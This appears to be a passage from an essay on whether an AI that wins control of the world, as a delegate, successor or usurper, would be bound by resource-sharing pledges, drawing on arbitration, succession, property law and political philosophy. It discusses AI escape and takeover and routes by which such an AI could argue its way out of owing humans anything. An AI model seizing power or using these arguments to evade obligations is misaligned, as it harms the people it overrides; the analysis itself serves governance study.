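The judges left open whether a neighbour can sue for the money in such cases or only withhold the benefit. Losing the use of the road is a serious threat to a Liverpool homeowner but would be no threat to an AI that controlled the roads, although the AI could still owe the money.

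### Five ways to bind a company that didn't sign

American courts have often had to decide whether a company must obey an arbitration clause in somebody else's contract. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced this question in *Thomson-CSF, S.A. v. Evans & Sutherland Computer Corp.* (1995). Rediffusion, a British maker of flight simulators, had agreed to buy its imaging equipment only from Evans & Sutherland of Salt Lake City. The two companies tried to bind any future owner by defining "Rediffusion" in the agreement to include any company that controlled it. Thomson bought Rediffusion in 1993, after telling Evans & Sutherland that it was not adopting the agreement. Evans & Sutherland later tried to make Thomson arbitrate.

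The wording covered Thomson, just as "whoever wins" covers an AI victor, but the court held that this wasn't enough to bind it. The court recognised five grounds for binding a company that hadn't signed, and found that none applied to Thomson.

- **Incorporation by reference.** The outsider signs a separate contract that includes the clause. Thomson hadn't adopted any such document.
- **Assumption.** The outsider behaves as though it has taken on the duty. Flight attendants in an earlier case had done so by sending a representative to an arbitration. Thomson had always denied that it had any duty.
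- **Agency.** Someone signs on the outsider's behalf. Rediffusion signed its agreement years before Thomson bought it, so it couldn't have been acting for Thomson.
- **Alter ego.** The outsider dominates a signatory so thoroughly that the two are not really separate, or uses it to commit fraud or another wrong. Thomson controlled Rediffusion, but Evans & Sutherland couldn't show that the two had mingled their finances or abandoned corporate formalities.
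- **Estoppel.** An outsider that knowingly takes a direct benefit from the contract can't then deny its terms. In 1993 the same court bound a Norwegian accounting firm that had received an agreement about the use of the name "Deloitte", made no objection, and used the name. Thomson hadn't bought any imaging equipment from Evans & Sutherland or tried to enforce the exclusivity terms. If it had gained from removing a competitor, that gain came from buying Rediffusion.

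State law may supply other grounds, such as assignment and waiver, according to Practical Law's *Joining Nonsignatories to an Arbitration*. But the five grounds above are enough to show how differently the three kinds of AI victor would fare if a court treated an AI like a company.

| Ground | Delegate | Successor | Usurper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Possible, if it accepted terms of appointment that include the pledge | Possible, if it accepted such terms on taking office | Very unlikely |
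| Assumption | Weak, since it acts in the company's name | Good, if it treats the debt as its own | Only if it starts to do so after taking power |
| Agency | Binds the company it acts for | Only if someone signed for it with its authority | Only if someone signed for it with its authority |
| Alter ego | Weak while the board is in charge | Good, if it and the company have become one | Possible, if it works through a signatory it dominates |
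| Estoppel | The company usually takes the benefit | Good, if it claims rights under the agreement | Weak, since its gains come from seizing power |

*How the five grounds might apply to each kind of AI victor.*

The delegate's column is very weak, but this matters little because a company that wins through its AI is still the winner and owes the shares itself.

The successor is the most likely to be bound, especially if it is careless about paperwork. Courts look for shared offices and staff, common officers and mixed funds. An AI that paid its own electricity bills from the company's account would look like the company's alter ego. One that kept careful separate books might avoid being bound, as Thomson did, unless a court decided that it was using the company to cheat the people it owed.

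A usurper's best defence is the same as Thomson's. It can argue that it got whatever it has by taking control, and would have got the same without the agreement. It would lose this defence if it relied on the agreement, for example by demanding that the signatories obey a clause against sabotaging the winner.

Several incomplete grounds for binding an outsider to an agreement can't be combined into a sufficient one. The trial judge had bound Thomson by combining its control of Rediffusion, its advance notice of the agreement and its benefit from the purchase. The Second Circuit reversed the decision and required one complete ground. It was this careful even though an arbitration clause only determines where the parties settle a dispute, and American federal policy favours arbitration. Courts would probably be at least as careful before ordering an outsider to hand over half the world's resources.

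### Fair play

The signatories would also want a moral version of the argument, because a usurper may have closed the courts. H. L. A. Hart gave one that does not require a promise, in the same 1955 essay that discusses promises. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) quotes Hart's claim that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited.

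John Rawls added in 1964 that the scheme has to be just, benefit everyone in it, and need the cooperation of nearly all of them. Cooperating must involve some sacrifice, and people must be able to enjoy the benefits without doing their part. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme then has a duty to do their part.

Robert Nozick replied with a story about a public address system. Your neighbours find one and set up a rota, with your name on it, for playing records and telling amusing stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the programme. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, since you might prefer no entertainment at all to giving up a day for it. He also thinks the principle should at least require the benefits to outweigh the burden of doing one's share.

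Simmons thinks this story only shows why Rawls's word "accepted" matters. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and more intelligent, you have benefited without accepting anything. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Many benefits are "open", meaning people can't avoid them without serious inconvenience. Someone accepts an open benefit only if they understand that it comes from other people's cooperation and think it is worth what they must do in return.

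Acceptance is also different from consent. In another of Simmons's examples, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it, and he pays nothing. Once the well is working, he takes water home from it every night. He openly refused to consent, but he still owes his share because he takes the water.

A sharing agreement fits this principle awkwardly. Jones's neighbours had already dug the well and paid for it. The signatories who lose the contest for control of AI promised to hand over resources if they won, so they never have to. Hart's principle protects people who have restricted their own liberty "when required", and these signatories were never required to. Their case would be stronger if the agreement had also limited what they did during the contest, such as by forbidding attacks on each other's data centres. They would then have given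 something up, and whether the AI owed them anything in return would depend on what benefit it got and whether it accepted that benefit.

### The AI's existence

An AI's makers could say that they gave it everything, including its existence. Socrates made a similar argument when he refused to escape from prison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he acknowledged that he owed his birth, nurture and education to the laws of Athens, and compared the city's claim on its citizens to a father's claim on his children. An earlier version of the entry interprets this as an argument from gratitude.

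An AI can't accept its own existence, because before it exists there is nobody to accept it. Like the mad doctor's patient, it received intelligence without asking for it, though both may be glad of the result. Nor does an AI clearly accept its existence later by not shutting itself down when it could. Simmons doesn't think that people accept police protection just because they haven't emigrated, and shutting down is a much greater sacrifice than emigrating.

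Even if the AI did owe something for its existence, it would probably owe it to the wrong people. A usurper from a university laboratory would be indebted to the laboratory, and perhaps to everyone whose writing went into its training data, but not to the two governments that signed a sharing agreement and had no part in building it. The debt also wouldn't have a definite size. Gratitude might require the AI to treat its makers with consideration, but it is hard to derive a figure of 5,000 units from that. The agreement could supply the figure only if the AI's existence were a benefit of the agreement, and most developers would have built their systems without it.

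The argument from existence also proves too much. If creating an agent were enough to put it in its maker's debt, developers could impose any terms they liked on an AI by writing them down before switching it on. Nozick argued that someone who throws books into people's houses isn't entitled to demand payment for them. That person's claim would be no stronger if they had also created the recipients.

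### The peace in which it was built

The agreement might have given the AI a more specific benefit. Suppose the United States and China would otherwise have gone to war over AI, and the agreement kept the peace because each knew it would receive a share if it lost. Power stations kept running and chip factories stayed open. An AI developed in those conditions benefited from the signatories' restraint.

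This view is hard to apply to peace, which is an open benefit. An AI in a data centre can't refuse it while its neighbours have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the same difficulty for citizens, who can't be said to accept the security that the state provides. Simmons describes a salesman named Sam who works all day in a neighbourhood that the residents keep beautiful. Sam enjoys the gardens, but it would be laughable for the residents to call him a free rider and send him out to weed. Most AI systems would likewise be receiving a benefit they hadn't accepted.

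Some philosophers deny that a benefit must be accepted before it creates a duty. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that merely receiving a benefit can create a duty if the benefit is worth its cost. In his example, while you are away, three friends dig a trench that brings fresh water, and you owe them a share of the work once you are home and benefiting from it. He thinks this is reasonable for public goods because people often cannot agree on a price in advance. He also applies the principle to some artificial agents, by which he means governments and corporations, and an AI might be another such agent.

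On this account, whether the AI has a duty depends heavily on how likely the war was. In the earlier example, an AI victor holds 10,000 units and would give up 5,000 under the pledge. Suppose that war would have left it with 1 unit, and that without a war it would have won anyway. If the AI values every unit equally, the peace was worth 5,000 units to it only if war had been more likely than not. If it is as averse to risk as Forethought's two powers, a chance of war of about 7.5% would be enough. Two AI systems with the same history could therefore have different duties because they have different attitudes to risk. This is an odd result, but Nozick's condition about costs and benefits seems to require it.

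The signatories would also have to show that their agreement kept the peace. The peace might be due mostly to nuclear deterrence, trade, and the millions of soldiers, diplomats and taxpayers who never signed anything. If the AI owes something for the peace, it owes it to those people too.

### A share reserved for the AI

The signatories could make a better case by offering the AI something it could turn down. For example, the agreement might say that if a human power wins, any AI system that registered beforehand will receive 500 units to use as it likes. In return, a registered AI that wins must share on the same terms as everyone else. Registration is optional, and an AI that declines loses nothing it already has.

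This meets all three conditions in *Davies v Jones*, since a single document sets out the share, makes it conditional and lets the AI refuse it. In Simmons's terms the share is "readily available" rather than open, so taking it involves some effort, and an AI that makes the effort has clearly accepted it. The AI has no such choice about existence or peace. Offering the share comes close to offering the AI a deal directly, but the AI's duty wouldn't depend on its agreement. An AI that registered while announcing that it didn't feel bound would be in the same position as Jones at the well. The Second Circuit would take a similar view. Thomson's denials protected it from the claim that it had assumed the agreement, but the court said a direct benefit would have bound it anyway.

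The offer has to come while the AI might still lose, because an AI that already holds everything has no use for a reserved share.

How much the share is worth at that stage again depends on the AI. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning 10,000 units and will otherwise be left with 1. For an AI with logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth about as much as 16 units for certain, while registering is worth nearly 1,000. An AI that valued every unit equally would expect to lose by registering unless the reserved share were at least about 2,140 units. If it turned down 500 units for this reason, it would not be acting unfairly, and it would owe nothing on this ground if it won.

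Refusal also has to be a real option. If developers trained an AI to register, or shut down AIs that didn't, its registration would show about as much acceptance as the patient's injection. The same is true of an AI that couldn't understand the terms. So a company probably couldn't accept the terms for all its models by ticking a box, and the developers' control over an AI weakens their later claim against it.

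Unlike most of the legal grounds, this one doesn't depend on how the AI came to power. A delegate, a successor or an AI that later became a usurper could all have registered. But it can't bind a usurper that never registered. Such an AI might seize the reserved 500 units along with everything else, but it would be stealing them, not taking them under the agreement. The owners could demand their property back whether or not anyone had signed a sharing agreement.

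The AI could still dispute how much it owes. Simmons thinks people owe a share of the burden in proportion to the benefit they receive, so an AI that won, and never collected its 500 units, could argue that it got nothing and owes nothing. The signatories would reply that it had the guarantee throughout the contest, when it didn't know whether it would win, and that it owes them for this just as a homeowner owes an insurance premium even if the house never burns down.

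## The view that a successor inherits its predecessor's promises

An AI that signed nothing and accepted no benefit might still owe a share because it took a signatory's place. New landlords have to honour leases that earlier landlords granted, and finance ministers pay interest on bonds that governments sold before the ministers were born. Perhaps an AI victor that replaces a signatory likewise takes over the signatory's pledge.

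Whether a successor inherits its predecessor's promises depends on what makes duties pass from one holder to the next. It might be the property the successor takes, the organisation it carries on, the community it belongs to, or the particular thing the promise was about.

### Heirs

In early Roman law, an heir inherited a dead man's debts along with his property, and had to pay them even if they exceeded the value of the estate. In 531 the emperor Justinian let heirs limit their liability to the value of what they received, provided they drew up an inventory. Modern French law lets heirs accept the estate with all its debts, accept it with liability limited to the value of the assets, or renounce it. In England the executors pay the debts out of the estate before anyone inherits, so the heirs usually owe the creditors nothing personally.

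Like an heir who renounces an estate, an AI could avoid a signatory's debts by leaving the signatory's assets alone, but an AI that held most of the world's resources is very unlikely to have done so. It couldn't fairly keep the assets and renounce the debts. Under the French Civil Code, an heir who hides part of the estate loses the right to renounce it and must take on all the debts.

If an AI counts as an heir that accepted the debts only up to the value of the estate, a few months' difference in when it takes over could change what it owes by a factor of 500. Suppose it takes over one of Forethought's two powers when that power has only 10 units, and then wins 10,000. It would then owe at most 10 units. If it took over just after the power had won, the estate would be worth 10,000 units and the AI would owe the full 5,000.

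In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson denied that heirs have any natural duty to pay the debts they inherit. He argued that land returns to society when its owner dies, and that society may give it to the children on condition that they pay the creditors. Their duty is therefore "municipal only, not moral", meaning that it comes from a country's domestic law. If Jefferson was right, an heir owes the money because a legislature has authority over both heir and creditor. An AI that took over a company in a working legal system would be in the heir's position, but an AI that had abolished the legislature would not.

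### Companies

A company with new directors, staff and shareholders still owes whatever it owed before, because it is the same company. This makes the gradual successor the easiest kind to deal with. If an AI gradually takes over the running of a firm that signed a windfall clause, the firm still owes the payment on all its profits, including those the AI earned, so the 10-unit limit doesn't apply. The AI is in the same position as any chief executive who arrived after the signing.

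The harder case is an AI that takes over a company's business but not the company itself. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Burns International Security Services, Inc.* (1972) concerned guards at a Lockheed plant in California. In April 1967 their union signed a three-year contract with their employer, Wackenhut. Two months later Wackenhut lost the job to a competitor, Burns, which knew about the contract. Burns started work with 42 guards, 27 of whom it had hired from Wackenhut, and refused to bargain with their union or honour its contract. The National Labor Relations Board ordered it to do both.

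The justices agreed unanimously that the contract didn't bind Burns, but held by five votes to four that Burns had to bargain with the union. That duty came from labour law, not from Wackenhut's contract, and it applied because Burns had chosen to take over most of a workforce that had recently elected the union. Burns had bought nothing from Wackenhut and had no dealings with it, and doing the same work in the same place with the same people wasn't enough to pass on the old terms. The Court contrasted this with a merger, where the surviving company generally takes on the disappearing company's obligations.

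By analogy, an AI that took over a signatory's customers and staff, but not the signatory itself, might have to negotiate with the other signatories but wouldn't have to hand over the agreed share. Even the duty to negotiate might be weak. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the buyer of a business didn't have to arbitrate with the union that represented the sellers' workers, because it had hired too few of them for real continuity. An AI that replaced a company's staff with copies of itself would have even less continuity, so replacing more of the staff could keep it from counting as a successor.

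One of the Court's reasons in *Burns* was that imposing the old terms on a new employer can be unfair to either side, because a union may make concessions to a struggling employer that it would never make to a rich one. This reasoning applies well to sharing agreements. The equal split in Forethought's example suits two powers that have even odds and strongly dislike risk. An AI that had better odds, or didn't mind risk, might never have agreed to it.

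Debtors could try to escape their debts by moving their business into a new company. American courts generally don't hold the buyer of a company's assets responsible for the company's debts, but they make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale is really a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the sale was meant to cheat creditors. If an AI running a signatory company set up a new company, moved the signatory's data centres into it and left the windfall clause behind, at least one of these exceptions would probably apply. The AI would also struggle to argue that it had no connection to the old company.

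### States

After an election or a coup, the new government inherits the country's treaties, because the state made them and the state still exists. Governments don't always accept this. The Bolsheviks cancelled the tsar's foreign debts in 1918. French bondholders formally kept their claim because the Russian state still existed, but they had to wait until the 1990s for a partial settlement.

The rules differ when one state takes over responsibility for a territory's foreign relations from another. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) has separate rules for three situations.

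- Under Article 16, a former colony starts with a clean slate. It doesn't have to keep a treaty merely because the treaty applied to its territory before independence.
- Under Article 34, when part of a state breaks away or a state splits up, its treaties continue to bind the new states. The exceptions are where the states concerned agree otherwise, or where continuing would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.
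- Under Articles 11 and 12, boundaries survive any succession, and so do certain duties about the use of a territory that attach to the territory itself.

An AI that replaced a signatory state would presumably ask for the clean slate, while the other signatories would argue for continuity. The reason for the clean slate gives the AI's position some support. *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* (Dumberry 2015) explains that the UN's International Law Commission wanted to protect the right to self-determination of peoples whose colonial rulers had made treaties without them. For a time the Commission planned to give some breakaway regions a clean slate too, depending on whether they had really taken part in making the old state's treaties. Under that test, an AI that a signatory built, owned and put to work would have a good case for a clean slate, unless it had helped to negotiate the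 agreement.

Dumberry thinks the scheme is incoherent for treaties between two states, because such a treaty depends heavily on who the parties are. A state that makes a treaty with one country might not have made the same treaty with another. The Commission relied on this point when it denied former colonies automatic succession to two-party treaties, but it applied automatic succession to the same kind of treaty when states broke up, apparently without noticing the inconsistency. States have mostly ignored the rule for breakups. When Czechoslovakia dissolved in 1993, the Czech Republic favoured continuity, but it negotiated with each of its treaty partners, and almost all the treaties survived by agreement.

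Forethought's deal between the United States and China would be a treaty of this kind. China might promise half of everything to the United States, a country it has dealt with for a long time, but be unwilling to promise anything to whatever replaced it. An AI that took over America's side of the treaty would inherit a claim on China as well as an obligation to it. China might object to the AI's claim as strongly as the AI objected to the obligation.

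Drafters can't avoid this problem by stating that the agreement binds all successors. Under Article 10, a clause that makes a successor state a party takes effect only if the successor expressly accepts in writing, much as a third state must. Under Article 8, even an agreement between the old state and the new one doesn't by itself transfer the old state's duties towards its other treaty partners.

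Only 22 states had ratified the 1978 Convention by March 2014. It also has what the lawyer Brigitte Stern, whom Dumberry quotes, called a "hidden defect", because it sets out what new states inherit but a new state hasn't signed it. A successors clause in a sharing agreement would have the same defect, since the AI never made that promise either. Something outside the agreement would have to give the clause its force.

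Among states, that something could be custom or a shared interest in stability. *Traditions of Early American Treaty Inheritance* argues that the United States came to accept inheritance as the norm for treaties that had applied to the thirteen colonies, although as a former colony it had a good excuse to start afresh. Debts fall under a separate treaty, which the Centre for International Law reproduces as *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives, Debts*. If a state broke up, the treaty would divide its debts among the new states in equitable proportions, taking account of the property each received. It would pass no debts to a former colony without an agreement. The treaty is not in force because too few states have ratified it.

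The 1978 rules apply only to successions that comply with international law. An AI that conquered a country would fall outside them, so nobody could use Article 34 to hold it to the country's treaties.

### Whether one generation can bind the next

Jefferson's remarks about heirs led to a broader claim, which he thought self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". This means that the living may use the earth and take its produce, but can't leave it burdened with debt. Otherwise the earth would belong to the dead, because one generation could spend the income of several later ones.

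To find out how long a nation's promises could last, Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year. Half the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and after that the majority who made a promise would no longer exist. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that a nation's debts, constitution and laws cannot validly last longer.

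In one example, Jefferson supposed that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", on the terms that the lenders would get no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year forever. He thought that the next generation would owe nothing. A sharing agreement is similar because its signatories get reassurance now in return for a payment that someone else may have to make.

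Forethought's more modest 20-year deal comes close to Jefferson's limit, while a promise of half the galaxies forever goes far beyond it. But an AI might win within a few years, when nearly everyone who made the promise is still alive. The AI could not then use Jefferson's limit as an excuse to break the promise. The limit wouldn't oblige the AI to keep the promise either, because it restricts how long a society can bind itself and doesn't address whether the society can bind outsiders. Jefferson compared two generations to two independent nations, and that comparison would fit an AI victor better than a later human generation.

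In his February 1790 letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied that nature gives the living a title to the earth only "in its natural State". He argued that the living owe the dead for improving it, and can meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes attached to those improvements. Debts can also benefit later generations, as when a country borrows to repel an invader. Madison therefore thought obligations could pass from one generation to the next, as long as the debts didn't exceed what the earlier generation had contributed.

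On this view, an AI that took over power stations, chip factories and libraries would have to respect their builders' wishes, and a sharing agreement is good evidence of those wishes. This goes further than the argument from fair play, because it applies even if the AI never accepted the benefit on any terms. But Madison's reply covers only improvements, and most of the resources that the signatories want to share, such as sunlight and distant stars, are still in their natural state. The signatories could argue that the AI reached the stars with inherited tools, but they would then have to work out how much of its success was due to them.

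Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against the French revolutionaries and their English admirers, and in it he rejected the idea that each generation starts afresh. He called society a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because its aims take many generations to achieve, he said, its partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He argued that the living may not dissolve it whenever they like.

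An AI that learned to think from centuries of human writing could have some claim to be a partner in science and art. Burke might not have admitted the AI, since he thought a divine order had assigned everyone a place in the partnership. Membership also doesn't settle what a partner owes. Burke's partners have a duty to preserve institutions that their ancestors built up slowly, and a pledge that two governments signed in a hurry last year is hardly one of those. His defence of "prescription", the title that an owner gains by holding property for a very long time, could even support a usurper's claim eventually.

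Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that an ancient agreement could by itself bind later generations, since this would require "the consent of the fathers to bind the children". He thought people owe allegiance to a government because society couldn't survive without it. He also thought they should nearly always keep the institutions they inherit, because human generations overlap. If a whole generation died at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the new one could choose its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. But among humans someone dies and someone is born every hour, so the young have to conform to the institutions that already exist.

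Hume's argument usefully distinguishes gradual AI takeovers from sudden ones. A system that joins a company and replaces its human directors one at a time over twenty years is in much the same position as Hume's young people. A system that pushes everyone aside in a week is like his butterflies. Hume's reason for continuity is the need for stability among people whose lives overlap, and a sudden, complete takeover removes most of that overlap. The humans would still be there and would still value stability, but they would no longer run any of the institutions.

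### Thompson's argument

In *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999), the philosopher Janna Thompson observes that people who feel special obligations to their nation or family often think they have responsibilities to its past members too. In her 2002 book *Taking Responsibility for the Past*, she argues for such responsibilities from the promises that living people make. Governments sign treaties meant to outlast everyone now alive, and citizens who support these treaties think their successors ought to keep them. They can't consistently demand this while ignoring what their own predecessors promised. For example, a New Zealand government that signs a climate agreement for the year 2100 can't consistently dismiss the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi as someone else's commitment.

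This argument requires a community that lasts, but it doesn't require anyone to have consented to the old promise or gained from it. Butt (2006) calls nations "historically continuous bodies", and this continuity can connect people to things their nation did before they were born.

The argument may apply even to an AI that expects to run for ever. Such an AI may well want to replace itself with better versions, and it may have made agreements that it wants them to keep. If it settles other star systems, it will have to rely on distant systems that it can't quickly consult to keep its promises. If it thought its successors *ought* to keep these promises, it would be making the same demand that Thompson's citizens make.

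An AI could avoid making this demand by building successors that keep its promises automatically. A person who sets an alarm clock doesn't think the clock has a duty to ring. Human parents and governments have to appeal to the next generation's sense of obligation because they can't design its members, but an AI might be able to design its successors. Thompson's argument therefore applies to an AI that makes moral claims on its successors, but not to one that merely controls them.

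Even an AI that did make moral claims could ask why it should honour promises made outside its own line of predecessors. It might keep every agreement its earlier versions made and say that the humans belonged to a different community. A usurper that governs in its own name could plausibly say this, but a successor that governs as the United States and signs new treaties in that name could not, because it is asking others to treat its promises as those of the country that made the earlier ones.

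### Duties that attach to land

Perhaps the signatories don't need any connection with the AI if the duty can follow the resources. Some promises work this way in English law. In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square, London, to a buyer who promised, for himself and later owners, to keep it as an open garden. A later owner, Moxhay, wanted to build on it. He knew about the promise but had never made it himself. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, stopped him. He thought it would be very unfair if someone could buy land cheaply because of such a promise and resell it for more the next day to a buyer who was free to ignore it.

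Later judges limited this rule to duties not to do something. In 1881 the Court of Appeal refused to make a building society repair houses on land it had taken over from a borrower, although an earlier owner had promised to keep them in repair. The House of Lords confirmed the limit in *Rhone v Stephens*, the case about the neglected roof. Lord Templeman explained that a restriction takes away part of what the owner has. If nobody may build on a field, its owner has no right to build there and can't sell that right to a buyer. A duty to repair or pay takes away none of the owner's rights, but requires the owner to do work or spend money. Imposing it on a buyer who never agreed to it would contradict the rule that a contract binds only its parties.

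A duty to hand over 5,000 units requires action. Drafters could try to turn it into a restriction by providing that nobody may take more than half of the resources. English courts look at the substance of a promise and ask whether the owner could keep it by doing nothing. An AI could leave half the stars alone by doing nothing, so this version would count as a restriction. The signatories might be just as happy with it, provided they could still reach their half.

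It would also fail because the person enforcing the restriction must normally own nearby land that benefits from it. Tulk still owned houses on the square, but the London County Council lost a case about a similar promise in 1914 because it had kept no land in the area. Most signatories would have no property near the resources they wanted to protect.

Under international law, duties attached to territory pass more readily to a successor state. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later argued that the treaty had lapsed when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Article 12 of the 1978 Convention reflects customary law, and that the treaty had created a territorial regime that bound Slovakia. The treaty required extensive construction, so such a regime can include duties to act as well as restrictions.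 But it concerned a particular stretch of river that the two countries controlled, and a general claim to half of a successor's wealth would be hard to describe as a rule about the use of territory.

A better approach might be to give the signatories property at the start. A bank with a mortgage on a house can sell it no matter who lives there, and trust property stays in the trust even if the trustee gives it to a friend. If each company put part of its computing hardware into a trust for the other signatories, their claim would follow the hardware and might even grow. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man had paid some of his life insurance premiums with other people's money. The House of Lords gave them a proportionate share of the £1 million payout, which was worth far more than he had taken. If the trust owned a tenth of the chips with which an AI won 10,000 units, its beneficiaries could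 argue for 1,000 of them. A court might reply that chips contribute less to the AI's winnings than premiums do to an insurance payout.

### Promising what nobody owns

Tulk could restrict the use of the garden because he owned it when he sold it, but the signatories don't own most of what they are promising to share. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, nearly all the energy within reach is in space, where no one owns it.

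States can't fix this by claiming the stars first. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which both the United States and China are parties, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Since 2015 American law has allowed citizens to own asteroid resources, but they acquire them by extraction. Two governments that agree today to divide a distant galaxy are like two fishermen who agree to divide the fish in a lake that neither owns. The agreement can bind each of them to share what he catches, but it doesn't bind a third fisherman who has never met them.

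The AI might have no better title than the signatories. If nobody can own a galaxy, a usurper that fills one with machines only controls it. This would weaken any claim by the AI that the signatories were trying to take its property, but it wouldn't give the signatories a property right of their own.

A promise about future property can bind the person who made it. In *Holroyd v Marshall* (1862), a Yorkshire mill owner had mortgaged his machinery, including any he might add later. The House of Lords held that the lenders' claim attached to the new machines as soon as he installed them, and took priority over another creditor's. If a company validly promised the other signatories half of whatever it later acquired in space, their claim could likewise attach when the company acquired it. An AI that then took over the company's holdings would take them subject to that claim. This would apply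 only to resources that a signatory had acquired before the AI did.

### Which AI victors would inherit the pledge

The company or state that a delegate acts for still owes the share, so the delegate doesn't need to inherit the promise. The signatories would have to rely on inheritance only if the delegate stopped acting for that company or state and kept the proceeds.

The case for inheritance is strongest for a successor, particularly one that keeps the old company or state in existence and claims its rights. It can't enforce the company's patents and collect its debts while disowning its promises. A successor that carries on the same organisation can owe more as its winnings grow, while one that has only taken over the assets may owe no more than they were worth on the day of the takeover. A successor might also owe less if it broke completely with the old organisation early on, and the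 signatories would want the agreement to forbid any transfer of a signatory's AI business to a company that hadn't accepted the pledge.

This view is hardest to apply to an AI that seizes power, which is the kind people fear most. Heirs, merged companies and most buyers of land receive what they have from someone else, along with that person's obligations. A usurper takes what it has without anyone passing it on. A thief who steals a car doesn't become liable for the owner's credit card bill. Similarly, an AI that escaped from a university laboratory and seized the world's power stations wouldn't become liable for their owners' promises just by taking the stations.

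There are two partial exceptions. In *Re Nisbet and Potts' Contract* (1906), the Court of Appeal held that an old restriction on building still applied to land after a squatter had occupied it long enough to gain title, because the land was already subject to the restriction when the squatter took it. A usurper might therefore have to respect restrictions on land that signatories had owned, such as a ban on building over a nature reserve, but these wouldn't entitle the signatories to half of its wealth or apply to any galaxy. The second exception applies if a usurper presents itself as the lawful government of a signatory state. Like a general after a coup, it would be claiming to speak for a state that still owed what it had promised. An AI that didn't need a seat at the United Nations could avoid this by governing in its own name.

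So an AI that took control most violently would owe the least under the agreement, although owners could still demand back whatever it stole.

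## The view that the duty to share does not depend on the promise

A hiker who finds an injured climber should call for help, even if she never promised to help anyone. If she has stolen the only radio on the mountain, she has even more reason to call. On this view, an AI victor likewise owes humans something because of what it holds and what they need, regardless of who signed any agreement or whether the AI came to power as a delegate, a successor or a usurper.

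### Rawls's natural duties

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes natural duties from obligations, such as those that come from promising, marrying or running for office. Everyone has natural duties, whatever they have agreed to, and owes them to people in general. Rawls's examples include helping someone in need or danger when the risk or loss to oneself isn't excessive, not harming others, and not causing unnecessary suffering. He says a promise not to kill is normally "ludicrously redundant", and that nobody can excuse cruelty by saying they never promised to be kind.

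Part of a sharing agreement might be redundant in the same way. If an AI took the farms and power stations and left people to starve, it would do them a terrible wrong whether or not anyone had signed a pledge.

These duties may not require very much, however. In the earlier example, an AI victor holds 10,000 units and leaves each of the two powers with 1, down from the 10 each has today. Restoring both to 10 would take 18 units, less than 0.2% of what the AI has, and it could hardly call that loss excessive. It could say that about losing 5,000 units, though, and Rawls releases people from the duty to do great good when doing so would mean a considerable loss to themselves.

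Rawls also describes a natural duty of justice, which could require more. People must comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and help to create just arrangements where there are none, if they can do so without too great a burden. According to Dworkin's summary in *The Original Position*, Rawls considers arrangements just if everyone has the greatest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and inequalities exist only if they benefit the worst-off. An AI that kept all 10,000 units would have to show that this left humans better off than a more equal division would. It might be able to show this for the part it used to run hospitals, but hardly for galaxies it used for its own projects.

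The difficulty is that the duty covers only institutions that "apply to us". A fisherman in Peru has no duty to pay Danish taxes, however fair Denmark's tax system may be. A successor that governs through an existing state is plausibly subject to that state's institutions. A usurper could say that it shares no institutions with humans, which would leave it only the duty to help create some when this takes a modest sacrifice.

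### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon's account of promising doesn't cover an AI that has given no assurances, but he also has a more general theory of what people owe each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply this test, one compares individuals' objections to a principle with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. Each comparison is between two people, so the headaches of a thousand people can't outweigh one person's loss of a leg.

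Scanlon uses this test to support a Rescue Principle. If someone can prevent something very bad from happening to another person by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to. The person in danger has a far stronger objection to not being helped than the rescuer has to helping. Under this principle, an AI victor would clearly have to give up the 18 units.

Ashford argues that the same reasoning supports a much stricter principle, requiring even great sacrifices, such as giving most of one's income to aid agencies. But this stricter principle might not get the signatories their 5,000 units either, because once people were safe, healthy and well fed, the AI might have nothing very bad left to prevent.

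A better argument for a large share questions the AI's ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to rich people who say that their money is their own. First, a person can own something and still have a duty to give it away. Second, if Scanlon's test applies to everything, it also applies to property rules, and people left with almost nothing would reject a rule that let others keep almost everything.

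Suppose, for example, that all humans are equally rich and hold 20 units between them, that the AI holds the other 9,980 or so, and that everyone's welfare depends on the logarithm of their resources. If the AI hands over one unit, every human becomes 5% richer and the AI becomes 0.01% poorer. Each human therefore has a stronger objection to the AI keeping the unit than the AI has to giving it up. This remains true until each side holds about 5,000 units, when transferring one more would make every human 0.02% richer and the AI 0.02% poorer. On these assumptions, the test supports a half share for humans, as the pledge does.

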